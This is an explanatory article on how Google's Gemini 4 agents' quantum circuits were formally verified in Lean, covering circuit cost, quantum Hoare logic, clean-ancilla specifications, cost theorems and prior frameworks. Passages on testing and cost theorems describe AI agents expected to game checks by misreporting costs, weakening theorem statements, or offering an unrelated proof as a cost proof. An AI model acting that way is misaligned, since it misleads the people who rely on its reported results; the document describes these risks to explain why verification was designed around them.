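# Formal verification of the quantum circuits found by Google's Gemini 4 agents

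## Quantum circuits, their cost, and why these ones cannot be tested

A quantum circuit is a fixed sequence of operations for a quantum computer. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published circuits that teams of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 models had designed, together with computer-checked proofs that each circuit does its job at a stated cost. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) first reported the results on 9 November, and its third version, posted on 17 November, gives the current figures. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) announced the work to the public on 23 November.

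The agents worked on five problems: searching an unsorted list with several queries at a time, computing the arcsine of a number, simulating how a fast particle slows down in fusion fuel, simulating the electrons and nuclei of a light-sensitive molecule, and finding energy levels in cytochrome P450, an enzyme family that breaks down most medicines. The largest saving over earlier constructions was a factor of 290, for the arcsine.

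### Qubits, gates and ancillas

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit has two basic states, |0⟩ and |1⟩, and can also be in a superposition of them, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The amplitudes α and β are complex numbers that satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measuring the qubits gives a single n-bit string and destroys the superposition. The probability of getting the string x is |αₓ|², where αₓ is the amplitude of |x⟩.

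The tutorial *Quantum Algorithms in Lean* follows the textbook model, in which gates are unitary maps, meaning linear maps that preserve the length of the vector of amplitudes. Every such map has an inverse, so no gate can erase information. The Hadamard gate, for example, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying it twice to |0⟩ gives |0⟩ again, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel. Quantum algorithms rely on this kind of cancellation to make wrong answers less likely.

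Most computations also need extra qubits as scratch space. These are called ancillas and start in |0⟩. Unlike in ordinary programming, a value left in an ancilla can ruin the computation even if nobody measures it. For example, a Hadamard gate turns a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into |0⟩ with certainty. But if an earlier step copied the qubit's bit value into an ancilla and left it there, the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. The two qubits are then entangled, meaning that neither has a definite state of its own. Measuring the first qubit after the Hadamard gate now gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, because the two contributions to |1⟩ come with different ancilla values and can no longer cancel.

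A circuit therefore has to return each ancilla to |0⟩, usually by reversing the steps that filled it, which programmers call uncomputing. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* that this takes qubits as well as gates, because a temporary value occupies its ancillas until the circuit uncomputes it. They also note that a circuit cannot read an intermediate value to choose which code to run next, because an input may be in superposition. Every branch has to go into the gate sequence, and each one adds gates even if it matters only for a few inputs.

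### What a circuit costs

The qubits in today's quantum computers are noisy. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), these machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise a practical advantage. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) cites a circuit that adds 4-bit numbers in ten layers of gates and succeeds 70 to 80 per cent of the time on a chip from the company IQM. To deal with this noise, error correction spreads one logical qubit over many noisy physical ones and repairs errors as they occur. All five problems assume error-corrected machines, and their qubit counts are in logical qubits.

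On most planned error-corrected machines, Clifford gates require far fewer resources than other gates. They include the Hadamard gate and the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. Control software can keep track of many Clifford gates without touching the qubits, or can absorb them into measurements. But Clifford gates alone are not enough for general quantum computing, and an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit made only of them. The usual addition is the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4) and leaves that of |0⟩ alone. Each T gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state", and preparing these states takes most of the resources needed to run a circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore count only the T gates.

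Arithmetic circuits consist largely of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate takes three bits a, b and c and replaces c with c ⊕ ab, which flips c only when a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, the gate acts as a reversible AND. Each Toffoli gate is counted here as four T gates, which are used to write the AND of a and b into a clean ancilla. Running those gates backwards to clear the ancilla would take four more, so the circuit instead applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and measures it. If the outcome is 0, nothing more is needed. If the outcome is 1, the state has picked up a factor of −1 wherever a and b are both 1. A controlled-Z gate on a and b, which is a Clifford gate, removes this factor, and a flip resets the ancilla. The erasure therefore uses no T gates. Craig Gidney used this method in 2018 to halve the number of T gates needed for quantum addition.

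Shirobokov and colleagues compare whole circuits by their spacetime cost Q·T, where Q is the peak number of logical qubits, including ancillas, and T is the total number of T gates. Their cytochrome P450 circuit has 333 logical qubits and 1,310,839,337 T gates, so its spacetime cost is about 4.37 × 10¹¹. The product is a reasonable measure of the resources tied up if a machine consumes magic states at a fixed rate, because the number of T gates then determines how long the run takes and the number of qubits determines how much of the machine it occupies. Other kinds of machine would weigh qubits and gates differently. The measure also discourages lopsided designs. A designer can often save T gates by using many more ancillas for lookups, or save a few qubits by repeatedly recomputing the same values, but either change lowers Q·T only if it reduces one quantity by a larger factor than it increases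 the other. The measure for the search problem is instead the expected number of rounds of queries.

### Why running or simulating them is out of reach

Programmers can test code by running it, but no existing quantum computer has nearly enough logical qubits to run the largest of these circuits. That circuit, for the light-sensitive molecule, needs 6,033 logical qubits. Storing three 8-bit coordinates for each of 234 particles takes 5,616, and the other 417 are ancillas. Shirobokov and colleagues place this circuit and the fusion circuit in a projected class of machines with about 10,000 logical qubits, able to run about 10¹¹ T gates.

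The alternative is to simulate the quantum computer on an ordinary one. The direct method stores all 2ⁿ amplitudes of an n-qubit state and updates them gate by gate. At 16 bytes per amplitude, this takes 16 gigabytes of memory for 30 qubits and 16 terabytes for 40, according to the lecture notes *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026). A general state of 50 qubits has 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and needs about 18 petabytes.

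The record for simulating general circuits is also 50 qubits. De Raedt and colleagues set it on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, beating the previous record of 48. The 16,384 processors available to them had only an eighth of the memory needed to store the state, so they compressed each amplitude from 16 bytes to 2, which reduced precision and increased computing time. Of the simulators considered in *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), theirs is the only one shown to go beyond 42 qubits. Each further qubit doubles the memory required. It also doubles the work per gate, because a gate generally changes every amplitude. At 16 bytes per amplitude, the circuits would need the following.

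| Circuit | Logical qubits | Memory for a general state |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation record | 50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bytes |
| Arcsine | 100 | 2.0 × 10³¹ bytes |
| Cytochrome P450 | 333 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰¹ bytes |
| Stopping power in fusion fuel | 4,338 | 1.2 × 10¹³⁰⁷ bytes |
| Light-sensitive molecule | 6,033 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸¹⁷ bytes |

Compression by a factor of eight, as on JUPITER, buys three qubits.

Specialised simulators can handle more than 50 qubits when a circuit has structure they can exploit. De Raedt and colleagues describe tensor networks, which store states with little entanglement compactly and have been used to compute a small fraction of the amplitudes for systems of up to 100 qubits. Another method cuts a circuit at its entangling gates and has reached 64 qubits on modest hardware, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of cuts. These methods suit shallow circuits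 or circuits with few entangling gates, but the fusion and molecule circuits have around 10¹¹ T gates each.

The arcsine circuit is a partial exception. The agents first searched for it among kickmix circuits, which use a restricted set of gates. When the input to a kickmix circuit is a single bit string, the state remains a single bit string, up to a sign, at every step. An ordinary computer can track that string whatever the number of qubits, so it can quickly test the circuit one input at a time. The final arcsine circuit, however, uses gates outside this set.

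### Why small tests do not settle the large case

A scaled-down version can be tested, but it is a different circuit, with narrower registers, smaller tables and fewer steps. In the fusion problem, the simulated system has 218 electrons, and each component of an electron's momentum is a whole number between −31 and 31. The sum over all the electrons can reach 6,758, which takes 14 bits with the sign. If a designer had allowed only 10 bits, the sum would fit for up to 16 electrons, so any test of that size or smaller would pass, but the full circuit would overflow.

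Small errors are even harder to catch. The molecule circuit repeats its basic unit, the walk step, about 3.3 million times, and its total error must stay within 0.01. Errors in successive steps can add up, so the average error per step must stay within about 3 × 10⁻⁹. An error of 10⁻⁷ per step would add at most 0.0001 to the total error in a thousand-step test, where it would be mistaken for rounding error, but it could add 0.33 over the full run.

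Even at full size, testing a circuit only on bit strings would miss some errors. For example, a faulty gate that multiplies |1⟩ by −1 still returns the correct bit for inputs 0 and 1. But it changes the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so a later Hadamard gate always gives 1 instead of 0. For the search problem, no finite set of tests could be enough, because the claim covers every sufficiently long list.

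Passing tests is weaker evidence for these circuits than it would be for a human design, because an automated search found them. The search keeps the lowest-cost candidate that passes, and omitting the gates that handle a rare input lowers the cost. Shirobokov and colleagues expected agents to game checks in similar ways, for instance by misreporting costs or weakening the statement they had to prove. Earlier automatic optimisers mostly avoided this problem. As Gu and colleagues point out, they applied rewriting rules known to preserve what a circuit does, which keeps the result correct but confines the search to variations of an existing design. An agent that replaces the design altogether needs another way to show that the new one works.

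### What a proof assistant does

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. The user defines objects, states a theorem about them and supplies a proof. Lean treats the theorem as a type, in the programming sense, and the proof as a value of that type, so it checks a proof by checking that the types in a program fit together. Proofs can be long, but much of the writing is automatic. Commands called tactics look for the steps, and a language model may write the commands.

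Nobody has to trust the tactics or the model, because a small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks the complete record of logical steps they produce against the theorem. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, calls the kernel a "small trusted core". If a faulty tactic or an agent produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is one short program that experts can examine, and it stays the same from one proof to the next. Shirobokov and colleagues have released their proofs, so others can repeat the check.

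*Quantum Algorithms in Lean* works through the Deutsch–Jozsa problem, a small case that shows how a proof can cover every input without running anything. The task is to determine whether a function f from n bits to one bit is constant or balanced (equal to 1 on exactly half of its inputs), given a promise that it is one or the other. A deterministic program on an ordinary computer may have to evaluate f as many as 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 times. The quantum algorithm puts n qubits into an equal superposition of all inputs, uses one call to f to flip the sign of each x for which f(x) = 1, and applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit. The amplitude of the all-zeros string is then the average of (−1)^f(x) over all x. This average is 1 or −1 if f is constant, so the measurement always gives all zeros, and it is 0 if f is balanced, so the measurement never does.

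For n = 10 there are more than 10³⁰⁶ balanced functions. The argument covers all of them at once because it uses only the fact that half the values are 1. The Lean version holds for every n, and a companion theorem shows that the algorithm calls f exactly once.

The tutorial's other example is a circuit that prepares the state (|0…0⟩ + |1…1⟩)/√2 on n qubits with one Hadamard gate and n − 1 controlled-NOTs. One proof shows that the circuit is correct for every n from 2 upwards, and another shows that it uses n gates. Measuring the qubits would be a poor test of this circuit, because it would give all zeros half the time and all ones half the time, as would a device that chose between the two strings by tossing a coin. The first proof rules out such a device because it also establishes the cross terms between the two strings, which are 1/2 in the quantum state and 0 for the coin toss.

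Proofs about large circuits can be short for the same reason. A gate on 6,033 qubits is represented by a symbol with known properties, so no one has to write out a matrix with 2⁶⁰³³ rows. A bound on the error of one walk step, combined with a lemma on how errors add up, gives an error bound for millions of steps.

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written. If the theorem omitted the requirement that ancillas be clean, or did not count Toffoli gates, even a correct proof would be of little use. The researchers therefore wrote the theorem statements themselves and left the circuits and proofs to the agents.

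## How Lean states that a quantum program is correct and what it costs

To write those statements, the researchers first had to define in Lean what a quantum program is, what makes one correct and how to count its cost. Lean libraries already covered some of the mathematics. Mathlib, Lean's main community library of mathematics, has linear algebra, limits and infinite sums. Lean-QuantumInfo, part of the physics library Physlib, has the core objects of quantum information. But reasoning about programs also requires a programming language and a logic, which Shirobokov and colleagues added.

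Their logic is based on Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969 for ordinary programs. Its statements are Hoare triples of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if the program S starts in a state that meets the condition P, it ends in a state that meets the condition Q. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a true triple about a program that adds 1 to x. Quantum Hoare logic keeps this form but redefines states and conditions. The Google library follows the version in *Quantum Hoare logic with classical variables* (Feng and Ying, 2020), with some changes.

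### The programming language

A program acts on a store of classical variables, each holding a whole number, and on one quantum register. Four commands change the state: assign a value to a classical variable, reset the register to |0⟩, apply a unitary map to it, and measure it and store the outcome in a classical variable. "Skip" does nothing, and "abort" halts without a result. Three constructions build larger programs by running one program after another, choosing between two, or repeating one while a condition holds. Branches and loops can depend only on classical variables, so a program that reacts to a qubit must measure it first.

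Feng and Ying's language is slightly larger, with true-or-false variables, random assignments and many separate quantum variables. The Google library encodes truth values as whole numbers, leaves out random assignment and treats all n qubits as a single system with 2ⁿ dimensions. Merging the qubits doesn't reduce what the language can express, but the user has to specify how a gate on two qubits acts on the whole register.

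### States and conditions

A measurement in the middle of a program splits the run into branches. If a program measures the qubit α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ and stores the outcome in x, it continues with x = 0 and the qubit in |0⟩ with probability |α|², or with x = 1 and the qubit in |1⟩ with probability |β|². The program's state has to record each branch's probability, quantum state and store (the values of variables such as x).

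The library does this with matrices. For a qubit in the state |ψ⟩ = α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the matrix |ψ⟩⟨ψ| has the two probabilities |α|² and |β|² on its diagonal and the cross terms αβ* and α*β off the diagonal, where the star marks the complex conjugate. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 1. Multiplying the matrix by the probability of a branch makes the trace equal to that probability, so one matrix holds both the quantum state and the probability of the branch. A classical-quantum state Δ is a function that assigns such a matrix Δ(σ) to every store σ. After the measurement above, Δ assigns |α|²|0⟩⟨0| to the store with x = 0 and |β|²|1⟩⟨1| to the store with x = 1. The traces add up to at most 1, and if they add up to less, the difference is the probability that the program never finishes.

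When two branches arrive at the same store, their matrices add. Feng and Ying chose this over keeping a list of separate branches because different mixtures can be physically identical. A qubit that is |0⟩ or |1⟩ with equal probability has the matrix I/2, where I is the identity. A qubit that is (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 or (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 with equal probability has the same matrix, so no measurement can distinguish the two. A list would treat them as different states and need extra rules to equate them.

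Conditions also have to change. An ordinary condition is either true or false of a state, but a qubit in superposition neither meets nor violates the condition "the qubit is |0⟩". In 2006, Ellie D'Hondt and Prakash Panangaden proposed that a condition should be a matrix M that equals its own conjugate transpose. The version here also requires M's eigenvalues to lie between 0 and 1. A state with matrix ρ then meets M to the degree tr(Mρ), the trace of the product, which is also between 0 and 1. The condition "the qubit is |0⟩" is the matrix |0⟩⟨0|, and α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ meets it to the degree |α|², the probability of measuring 0. Every state meets the identity matrix I to degree 1 and the zero matrix to degree 0.

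With classical variables in play, a condition Θ assigns a matrix Θ(σ) to each store. The degree to which a state Δ meets it is the sum over all stores:

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] = Σ_σ tr(Θ(σ) Δ(σ))

This number is the average result of a measurement, so an experimenter could estimate it by measuring enough copies of the state. Some other quantum logics use a stricter condition, which holds only if the state lies within a given subspace. Feng and Ying note that such conditions are easier to handle but cannot describe an algorithm that succeeds with, say, 90 per cent probability.

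### Triples and weakest preconditions

A triple {Θ} P {Ψ} in the library means that, for every initial state Δ,

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] ≤ E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ],

where P(Δ) is the state after the program has run. In words, the output meets Ψ at least to the degree that the input met Θ. Runs that never finish add nothing to the right-hand side, so a program that might loop forever cannot satisfy a triple that promises certain success. This is total correctness. Feng and Ying also define partial correctness, which counts an endless run as a success, but the Google library leaves it out.

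If the precondition Θ is 0, the left-hand side of the inequality is always 0 and the triple holds for every program, including useless ones. *QEDIA* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another Lean framework for quantum programs. For each example in the paper, Lean checks that at least one input meets the precondition to a degree above 0.

Proofs of triples run backwards. Given a program P and an output condition Ψ, the weakest precondition wp(P, Ψ) is the least demanding input condition that guarantees Ψ. In the ordinary example, substituting x + 1 for x in "x ≥ 1" gives "x + 1 ≥ 1", which is the same as "x ≥ 0". The quantum rules work in a similar way:

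- Skip leaves Ψ as it is, and abort turns it into 0.
- For an assignment x := e, the rule evaluates Ψ with the value of e in place of x.
- For a unitary map U, the result is U†ΨU, where U† is the inverse of U.
- For a reset, it is ⟨0|Ψ|0⟩ times I. The number ⟨0|Ψ|0⟩ is the degree to which |0⟩ meets Ψ, and the earlier state of the register no longer matters.
- For a measurement that stores its outcome in x, it is the sum over all outcomes o of Mₒ† Ψₒ Mₒ. Here Ψₒ is Ψ evaluated with x = o, and Mₒ is the matrix for that outcome. In a standard measurement of one qubit, M₀ = |0⟩⟨0| and M₁ = |1⟩⟨1|.
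- For P₁ followed by P₂, it is wp(P₁, wp(P₂, Ψ)), so the last command comes first.
- For a branch, it is the weakest precondition of the first program on stores where the test succeeds, and that of the second program elsewhere.

The rule for unitary maps follows from the trace identity tr(Ψ UρU†) = tr(U†ΨU ρ). The gate U turns ρ into UρU†, so measuring Ψ after the gate gives the same average as measuring U†ΨU before it. The library contains a theorem of this kind for all programs, E[Δ ⊨ wp(P, Ψ)] = E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ]. So {Θ} P {Ψ} is true exactly when Θ ≤ wp(P, Ψ) on every store, meaning that wp(P, Ψ) − Θ has no negative eigenvalues. Lean can check this inequality without running the program.

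### A worked example

For example, a program can reset a qubit by measuring it, recording the outcome in x, and applying the gate X, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, if x = 1. The output condition is "the qubit is |0⟩", written as |0⟩⟨0| on every store.

The calculation starts with the last command, the branch. If x = 1, the program applies X, and the rule for unitary maps gives the condition X|0⟩⟨0|X = |1⟩⟨1|. If x = 0, the program does nothing, and the condition stays |0⟩⟨0|. So just after the measurement, the qubit must be |1⟩ if the outcome was 1 and |0⟩ if it was 0.

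The measurement rule combines the two cases. Outcome 0 contributes |0⟩⟨0| · |0⟩⟨0| · |0⟩⟨0|, which equals |0⟩⟨0| because ⟨0|0⟩ = 1. Outcome 1 contributes |1⟩⟨1| in the same way. The weakest precondition is their sum,

|0⟩⟨0| + |1⟩⟨1| = I.

Every state of the qubit meets I with certainty, so the program always leaves the qubit in |0⟩.

Without the correction, the condition just after the measurement is |0⟩⟨0| for both outcomes. Outcome 0 still contributes |0⟩⟨0|. Outcome 1 contributes |1⟩⟨1| · |0⟩⟨0| · |1⟩⟨1|, which is 0 because ⟨1|0⟩ = 0. The weakest precondition is now |0⟩⟨0|. An input α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ meets it to the degree |α|², so the program succeeds only with the probability of measuring 0. If a programmer attached the correction to outcome 0 by mistake, both contributions would be 0. The weakest precondition would then be 0, and no input would lead to |0⟩.

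### Loops, and why existing proof tools did not fit

A loop may run any number of times, so the library computes its weakest precondition as a limit. For each number of steps, it takes the condition that guarantees success within that many steps. The weakest precondition is the least upper bound of these conditions.

For example, suppose a program starts with x = 1 and, as long as x = 1, resets a qubit to |0⟩, applies a Hadamard gate and measures the qubit into x. Each pass ends the loop with probability 1/2. The only requirement is that the program finish, so the output condition is I. The preconditions for finishing within one, two and three passes are I/2, 3I/4 and 7I/8. These increase towards I, so the loop finishes with probability 1, although no fixed number of passes guarantees this.

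This method needs every increasing sequence of conditions to have a least upper bound. Feng and Ying treat that as evident, but their definition requires a first-order formula over the classical variables to describe the stores on which a condition takes a given value. During the formalisation, Shirobokov and colleagues found that the limit of a sequence of conditions that meet this requirement may not meet it. Their library ensures that the limits exist by allowing any property of stores that Lean can express and restricting each program to finitely many classical variables.

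Lean already has tools that take a program and its conditions and generate the smaller statements a user must prove, such as the vcgen tactic and Loom, a framework for building program verifiers. *Quantum Algorithms in Lean* uses a tactic of this kind, mvcgen, for its textbook algorithms. But vcgen and Loom require every set of conditions, not just increasing sequences, to have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. True-or-false conditions meet this requirement. For example, the least upper bound of "P" and "Q" is "P or Q".

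Quantum conditions do not satisfy this requirement, even for a single qubit, because two of them may have no least upper bound. For example, ½I lies above both ½|0⟩⟨0| and ½|1⟩⟨1|, and no smaller condition does, so only ½I could be their least upper bound. But 0.7I + 0.3X also lies above both, and ½I does not lie below it, because the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 meets ½I to degree 0.5 and 0.7I + 0.3X only to degree 0.4. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore had to write their weakest-precondition rules from scratch.

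### The clean-ancilla definition

Most of the agents' circuits are meant to apply a particular unitary U to some target qubits, using ancillas that start and end in |0⟩. A single triple with one output condition cannot express this requirement. The program in the worked example satisfies {I} P {|0⟩⟨0|}, but so does a plain reset command, and so would many programs that also changed the rest of the register.

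The library's definition therefore uses a whole family of triples, one for every possible output condition M on the register. Let Π be the condition "all the ancillas are |0⟩". The matrix ΠMΠ then means "all the ancillas are |0⟩ and M holds". A program P implements U with clean ancillas if, for every M,

{Π U†MU Π} P {ΠMΠ}.

If an input's ancillas are clean, the left-hand condition is the probability that M would hold after applying U. The triple requires P to finish with clean ancillas and M satisfied at least that often. If an input has an ancilla in |1⟩, the left-hand condition is 0, so the triple requires nothing.

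Although each triple only requires P to satisfy its condition at least as often as U would, together they force the probabilities to be equal, because the family also includes the opposite condition I − M. Suppose that U would satisfy M with probability p, and that P finishes with clean ancillas and M satisfied with probability q. The triple for M gives p ≤ q. Let q′ be the probability that P finishes with clean ancillas and I − M satisfied. The triple for I − M gives 1 − p ≤ q′. The total probability that P finishes with clean ancillas is q + q′, which is at most 1. Hence q ≤ 1 − q′ ≤ p, and so q = p. It also follows that q + q′ = 1, so P always finishes and always cleans its ancillas.

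The output of P therefore meets every condition exactly as often as the output of U. A lemma of Feng and Ying implies that two states that agree on every condition are the same. If their matrices ρ differed, ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩ would differ for some vector |ψ⟩, so the two states would disagree on the condition |ψ⟩⟨ψ|.

The definition therefore rules out the faulty gate that multiplies |1⟩ by −1, which passes every test on bit strings. Suppose U should leave the qubit unchanged, and let M be the condition that the qubit is in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. On an input in that state, U meets M with certainty and the faulty gate never does, so the triple is false. The definition allows a program to differ from U only by a phase factor common to all inputs, which no measurement on the output can detect.

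Ren and colleagues had the same problem with the quantum Fourier transform, a standard part of many quantum algorithms. Their first triple specifies that the program turns each bit string into the correct output state, but it leaves an unknown phase for each bit string, and these phases could differ. To rule out such differences, they added a second triple, which specifies that the program turns the equal superposition of all bit strings into the all-zeros string. Together, the two triples determine the output for every input up to one common phase.

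A specification that requires exact agreement with U can still be used for approximate algorithms. In the fusion problem, the agents choose a unitary map W, prove that it approximates the true time evolution of the particles to within the allowed error, and then prove that the program acts as W whenever its ancillas start clean. Ren and colleagues instead include the error in the triple. For an input |ψ⟩, a target output |φ⟩ and an allowed error ε, their precondition is |ψ⟩⟨ψ|/(1 + ε) and their output condition is (|φ⟩⟨φ| + εI)/(1 + ε). If F is the degree to which the actual output meets |φ⟩⟨φ|, the triple implies 1 ≤ F + ε, so F is at least 1 − ε.

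### Cost as a theorem

A correct program can still use unnecessary gates. For example, inserting a T gate followed by its inverse adds two gates to a circuit's cost without changing what the circuit does. Each specification therefore requires a second theorem that bounds the cost.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how such a theorem can go wrong. Three controlled-NOT gates are enough to swap two qubits. An AI agent could prove that some circuit performs the swap and then present a proof that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1 as proof of the cost. Lean would accept both proofs, but the second does not refer to the circuit. In the Google specifications, the agents supply the circuit and its claimed cost together, and a counting function in the library computes the cost from the circuit.

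The simpler of the library's two counting methods applies to circuits without loops, which are built from nine kinds of gate, including Clifford gates, T gates, swaps and Toffoli gates. The number of qubits is part of a circuit's type in Lean, and the library counts each kind of gate separately. A specification assigns a weight to each kind, for instance by giving T gates a positive weight and Clifford gates a weight of zero. Measurements add nothing to the gate count. Where a measurement outcome selects between two branches, the library counts the branch with the higher weighted total. If one branch contains a Toffoli gate, weighted as four T gates, and the other is empty, the library adds four even if the first branch rarely runs. The total is therefore an upper bound for every run.

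That approach fails for loops with no fixed limit, such as the coin-tossing loop above, which can run for any number of passes and so has no largest possible cost. For such programs the library computes the expected cost. It multiplies the cost of each basic command by the probability that the program reaches it. The costs of consecutive commands are added, each side of a branch is weighted by its probability, and the cost of a loop is the limit of the cost of its first n passes as n grows.

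If each pass has a cost of 1, the coin-tossing loop has an average cost of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. A branch that takes a four-T-gate path half the time uses 2 T gates on average and 4 in the worst case. For complicated loops, a theorem in the library bounds the total cost by the cost per pass times the expected number of passes, and weakest preconditions can be used to bound that number.

The search problem uses expected cost because its programs check for success as they run and stop once they succeed. The specification assigns a cost of 1 to each round of queries to the oracle, the subroutine that recognises the items searched for, and 0 to every other operation. The four other problems use gate counts.

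The theorems also differ in scope. A fixed-size theorem covers one circuit with particular dimensions. The arcsine theorem, for example, covers all 2⁵⁰ combinations of values in the 25-bit input and output registers, and it shows that the circuit uses at most 3,698 T gates on 100 qubits. It doesn't cover a 26-bit version, which would be a different circuit with its own proof.

An asymptotic theorem covers a whole family of programs as the input size N grows. The library often requires the bound in such a theorem to have the form c·Nᵃ, and it ranks bounds by the exponent a first and the constant c second. A bound of 1,000·N² therefore ranks ahead of 2·N³, although it is higher for every N below 500. In the search problem, all the programs have the same exponent, so they are ranked by the constant, which the theorem guarantees for all sufficiently long lists.

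### Earlier frameworks

Researchers worked out most of this logic on paper well before anyone put it into Lean. Mingsheng Ying's *Hoare Logic for Quantum Programs* (2009, revised for a journal in 2011) adopted D'Hondt and Panangaden's matrix conditions and gave proof rules for partial and total correctness. Ying also used weakest preconditions to prove the rules relatively complete, meaning they can derive every true triple, given the necessary facts about matrices. *Reasoning about Parallel Quantum Programs* (2018) lists these rules. The ones for resets and unitary maps are the same backward calculations that the Google library uses. To verify a loop with Ying's rules, however, the user has to find an invariant, a condition that each pass preserves.

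Ying's original language had no classical variables, so a program had to store a loop counter in an infinite-dimensional quantum variable, which made proofs awkward. Feng and Ying added classical variables. By their account, they were the first to use quantum Hoare logic to verify all of Shor's factoring algorithm, including its classical steps. They wrote the proof by hand, so the result depended on readers checking the argument.

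That checking moved to proof assistants in stages. *Formal Verification of Quantum Algorithms Using Quantum Hoare Logic* (2019) presented QHLProver, which formalized Ying's logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. QHLProver covered partial correctness for programs without classical variables, and its main example was Grover's search algorithm.

Three other projects use Rocq, a proof assistant formerly named Coq. SQIR represents circuits directly, without a Hoare logic. Its developers used it to prove that a circuit optimiser preserves what circuits do, and later work built on it to verify an implementation of Shor's algorithm and a bound on its gate count. CoqQ returned to Hoare logic and added total correctness, with a computer-checked proof that its rules are sound, but it still had no classical variables. CoqQLR has them, and its paper, *Local Reasoning about Probabilistic Behaviour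 for Classical–Quantum Programs* (2023), verifies Shor's algorithm and the HHL algorithm for systems of linear equations.

Work in Lean followed in 2026. The QEDIA library builds on Ying's *A Practical Quantum Hoare Logic with Classical Variables, I* (2024), and its programs can use classical variables to select qubits from an array or set the angle of a gate. AI agents under human supervision wrote the library and verified eleven programs with it. One program tries up to N times to apply a gate, with a 3/4 probability of success each time. The proof shows that it applies the gate with probability at least 1 − 4⁻ᴺ. Others cover phase estimation and parts of simulations of interacting electrons. According to Zhang and colleagues, QEDIA proves no bounds on the number of gates or the running time. A smaller Lean package, *QHL-Lean* on Reservoir, also implements quantum Hoare logic with classical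 variables.

Lean-QuantumAlg states a quantum program's correctness and resource use together. Zhang and colleagues define a problem, an algorithm and a relation between them, which holds only if a single execution of the algorithm gives the right answer, restores any qubits it borrowed and stays within its resource limits. These limits cover repeated runs and classical calculations, which the Shor proof built on SQIR did not count. AI agents used the framework to verify nine algorithms, including quantum attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256, which are widely used for encryption and digital signatures. The RSA verification depends on 192,975 lines of Lean, but someone who already trusts the shared framework has to read only about 830 of them (0.43 per cent) to know what the final theorem means.

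Like QEDIA, the Google library has a Hoare logic with classical variables and total correctness, but it has no separately named qubits. Like Lean-QuantumAlg, it supports proofs of cost as well as correctness, and it adds expected cost. Lean-QuantumAlg requires every path with a positive probability to stay within budget. The coin-tossing loop could not meet any such budget, because its runs can be arbitrarily long.

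People have used QEDIA and Lean-QuantumAlg to verify known algorithms, whereas the Google agents had to find the programs as well as verify them.

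## The arcsin circuit

The arcsine is the only one of the five problems where the agents could search by testing before they used Lean, so the costs at each stage show how much each method contributed.

The arcsine of y is the angle whose sine is y. Quantum algorithms use it to turn a number stored in a register into an amplitude. Rotating a qubit from |0⟩ by an angle θ gives cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, so a circuit that computes θ = arcsin y and then rotates by θ makes y the amplitude of |1⟩. Häner, Roetteler and Svore (2018) explain in *Optimizing Quantum Circuits for Arithmetic* that the HHL algorithm for linear equations needs this step to move 1/x from a register into an amplitude. Quantum rejection sampling, which converts samples of one quantum state into a state with different amplitudes, also needs it. Shirobokov and colleagues note that loading probability distributions does too, and that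 the arcsine often accounts for most of the non-Clifford gates in such rotations.

### The task

The input y and the output b each have 25 bits: one for the sign, one for the whole-number part and 23 for the fraction. The circuit must carry out the map

|y⟩|b⟩|0…0⟩ → |y⟩|b + z(y) mod 2²⁵⟩|0…0⟩,

where z(y) is its approximation to arcsin y, counted in steps of 2⁻²³. Adding the result to b, instead of overwriting b, keeps the map reversible.

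The specification requires the error |z(y) − arcsin y| to be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ for each of the 2²⁴ + 1 = 16,777,217 inputs from −1 to 1. It also requires the program to perform the map above exactly on all 2⁵⁰ combinations of y and b, returning every ancilla to |0⟩. The agents can therefore approximate arcsin only through their choice of z.

One step of the output is 2⁻²³, or about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. The permitted error is slightly larger than one step, so most inputs have two acceptable answers and some have three.

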